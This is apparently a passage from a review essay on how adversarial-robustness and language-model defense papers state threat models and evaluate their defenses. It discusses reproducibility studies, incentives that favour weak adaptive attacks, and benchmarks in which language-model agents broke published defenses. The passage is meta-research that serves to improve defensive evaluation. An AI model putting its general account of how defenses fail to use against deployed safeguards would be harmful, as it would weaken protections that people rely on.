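Two reviewers read each paper and discussed it with a third present to settle disputes. They decided doubtful cases in the authors' favor and counted a mistake as absent if the authors had narrowed their claims to allow for it. Before these discussions, the reviewers' agreement across all ten mistakes was 0.832, where 1 is perfect and values above 0.8 count as reliable. But Arp and colleagues chose the papers as representative examples, not at random, and many were published before the 2019 guidelines.

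The result can't be applied directly to papers on adversarial examples. The designers of a malware detector may describe exactly what malware does to a computer without considering that an attacker could alter the file to evade the detector. Someone proposing a defense against altered inputs would almost certainly consider such an attacker, but might still describe the attacker vaguely.

In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Daniel Olszewski and colleagues (2023) examined code release over a longer period, using nearly 750 papers on machine learning and security from leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They found no statistically significant difference in the availability of code and other materials before and after the conferences introduced artifact evaluation, but materials that had gone through evaluation worked more often. The finding on availability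 appears to conflict with Mirkovic and Balenson's more favorable judgment, though the two may be compatible if availability improved mainly after 2022, when some rules became stricter.

### What has improved

A paper can describe the attacker, describe it precisely enough to test the claim, and test the defense against it. These are separate steps, and the evidence of improvement is better for some than for others.

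Most defense papers now seem to describe an attacker in some form. The defense papers from 2019 to 2021 usually did, and the recent language-model papers discussed earlier often do so in detail. There seems to be no comparable count from before 2018, so it is unclear how much of this is new. All nine ICLR papers concerned white-box attackers, but Athalye and colleagues selected them for that reason.

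Robustness claims have become more precise mainly where a standard test exists. An author who enters a model on RobustBench makes a testable claim almost automatically. Elsewhere, authors have to write their own definitions, and they use "white-box" in conflicting ways. Language-model defenses have no equally widespread standard. No survey appears to have counted how many language-model defense papers state a testable threat model.

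A precise threat model can also be unrealistic. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compares the threat models of the six most studied attacks with how 271 people in industry use AI. All of the threat models applied to practice, but researchers often assumed attackers had information they could rarely get from real systems. This is a weakness in an attack paper, since the attack may not work outside the laboratory. A defense paper's claim is stronger if the defense withstands such attackers, but the assumption may also lead designers to abandon defenses that would have been good enough for a particular company.

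There is little sign that designers have become better at testing their defenses against the attackers they describe. Outsiders defeated most of the defenses in the 2018, 2020 and 2025 studies discussed earlier, and the same kind of error recurred over those seven years. These studies do not give a failure rate for all defense papers, because attack researchers choose which defenses to examine and the thirteen in the 2020 study were meant as teaching examples.

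By 2020, designers had taken some of the advice. Those behind the thirteen defenses had attempted adaptive attacks, though incomplete ones. Many designers of language-model defenses then went back to testing against fixed collections of old attacks. Experience with image classifiers apparently did not carry over well to language models, perhaps because many of the researchers were new to the field.

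The figures for code release also don't show a clear trend, because the two counts are hard to compare. The 2018 count found complete code for four of nine defenses (44%) at a machine-learning conference. The later count found that 51% of papers had released code, but it covered mostly attack papers at security conferences.

### Why authors comply only in part

Lack of awareness explains some of the gap. Arp and colleagues contacted 135 authors whose papers were in their study, and 49 replied. All of them agreed that their paper might contain at least one of the ten mistakes, and on average they acknowledged about three. Yet the papers had discussed only 22% of the problems the reviewers found. The replies covered 13 of the 30 papers, and authors who accepted the criticism may have been more willing to answer. The replies also don't show whether authors learned about a problem later or knew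 about it and didn't mention it.

Publication favors weak tests, even if every author is honest. Suppose 100 designers each develop a defense, and only ten of the defenses work. Half of the designers run strong adaptive attacks, and the other half run weak ones that never succeed. Each group has five of the working defenses.

Of the 50 designers who run strong attacks, 45 find that their defense fails and give up, while the other five write a paper. All 50 who run weak attacks see good results and write a paper. Of the resulting 55 papers, 50 have weak evaluations and 45 describe defenses that don't work. Because the careful designers don't publish their failures, the published papers make designers look more careless than they are.

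A designer also has little to gain personally from spending another week on attacks. A stronger attack can only lower the robust accuracy in the paper or leave it unchanged, and if the accuracy drops to zero, the designer may have nothing to publish. Reviewers rarely know which attack the designer didn't try.

A vague threat model does little to hurt a paper's chances at review, and it makes its robustness claim harder to refute later. Space limits give authors a respectable reason to leave details out, as in the dispute over Sabre.

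Reviewers usually assess several papers in a few weeks, without pay, so they have reason to focus on what they can check by reading. To find out whether a paper's attacks were strong enough, they may have to install the code and design a new attack.

Researchers who specialize in attacks have a reason not to test each new defense. According to Carlini and colleagues in the 2025 paper, the academic community usually doesn't regard breaking a single defense as a research contribution. Attack researchers therefore tend to look for a weakness that many defenses share and publish papers that break eight to thirteen at once. A defense with an unusual flaw may go untested because it doesn't fit into such a group.

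Releasing code also makes it easier for others to publish a refutation. Apruzzese and colleagues call for a "just culture" around source code. The term comes from fields such as aviation, where it means that people can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment. If other researchers treated a broken defense as a normal correction, its designers would risk less by publishing everything. Outside demand for reliable figures is also weak. The surveys that Apruzzese and colleagues review, published between 2020 and 2022, found that many companies gave attacks on their models low priority.

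Some authors depart from the guidelines because they disagree with them. Apruzzese and colleagues defend papers that consider only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are likely in practice. They accept that others may think this violates Kerckhoffs' principle. Since the 2019 guidelines also accept black-box threat models, the disagreement is mainly about defenses that rely on attackers not knowing how the defense works.

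Easier checking could change some of these incentives. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a language-model agent broke 75% of 24 defenses that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of those with ordinary research code. Another agent broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the defenses with research code. The two sets contain different defenses, so messy code may not explain the whole gap. The models tested are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. If reviewers could run such an agent on every submission, designers would have a stronger reason to run the same attacks first and to release code that the agent can install.
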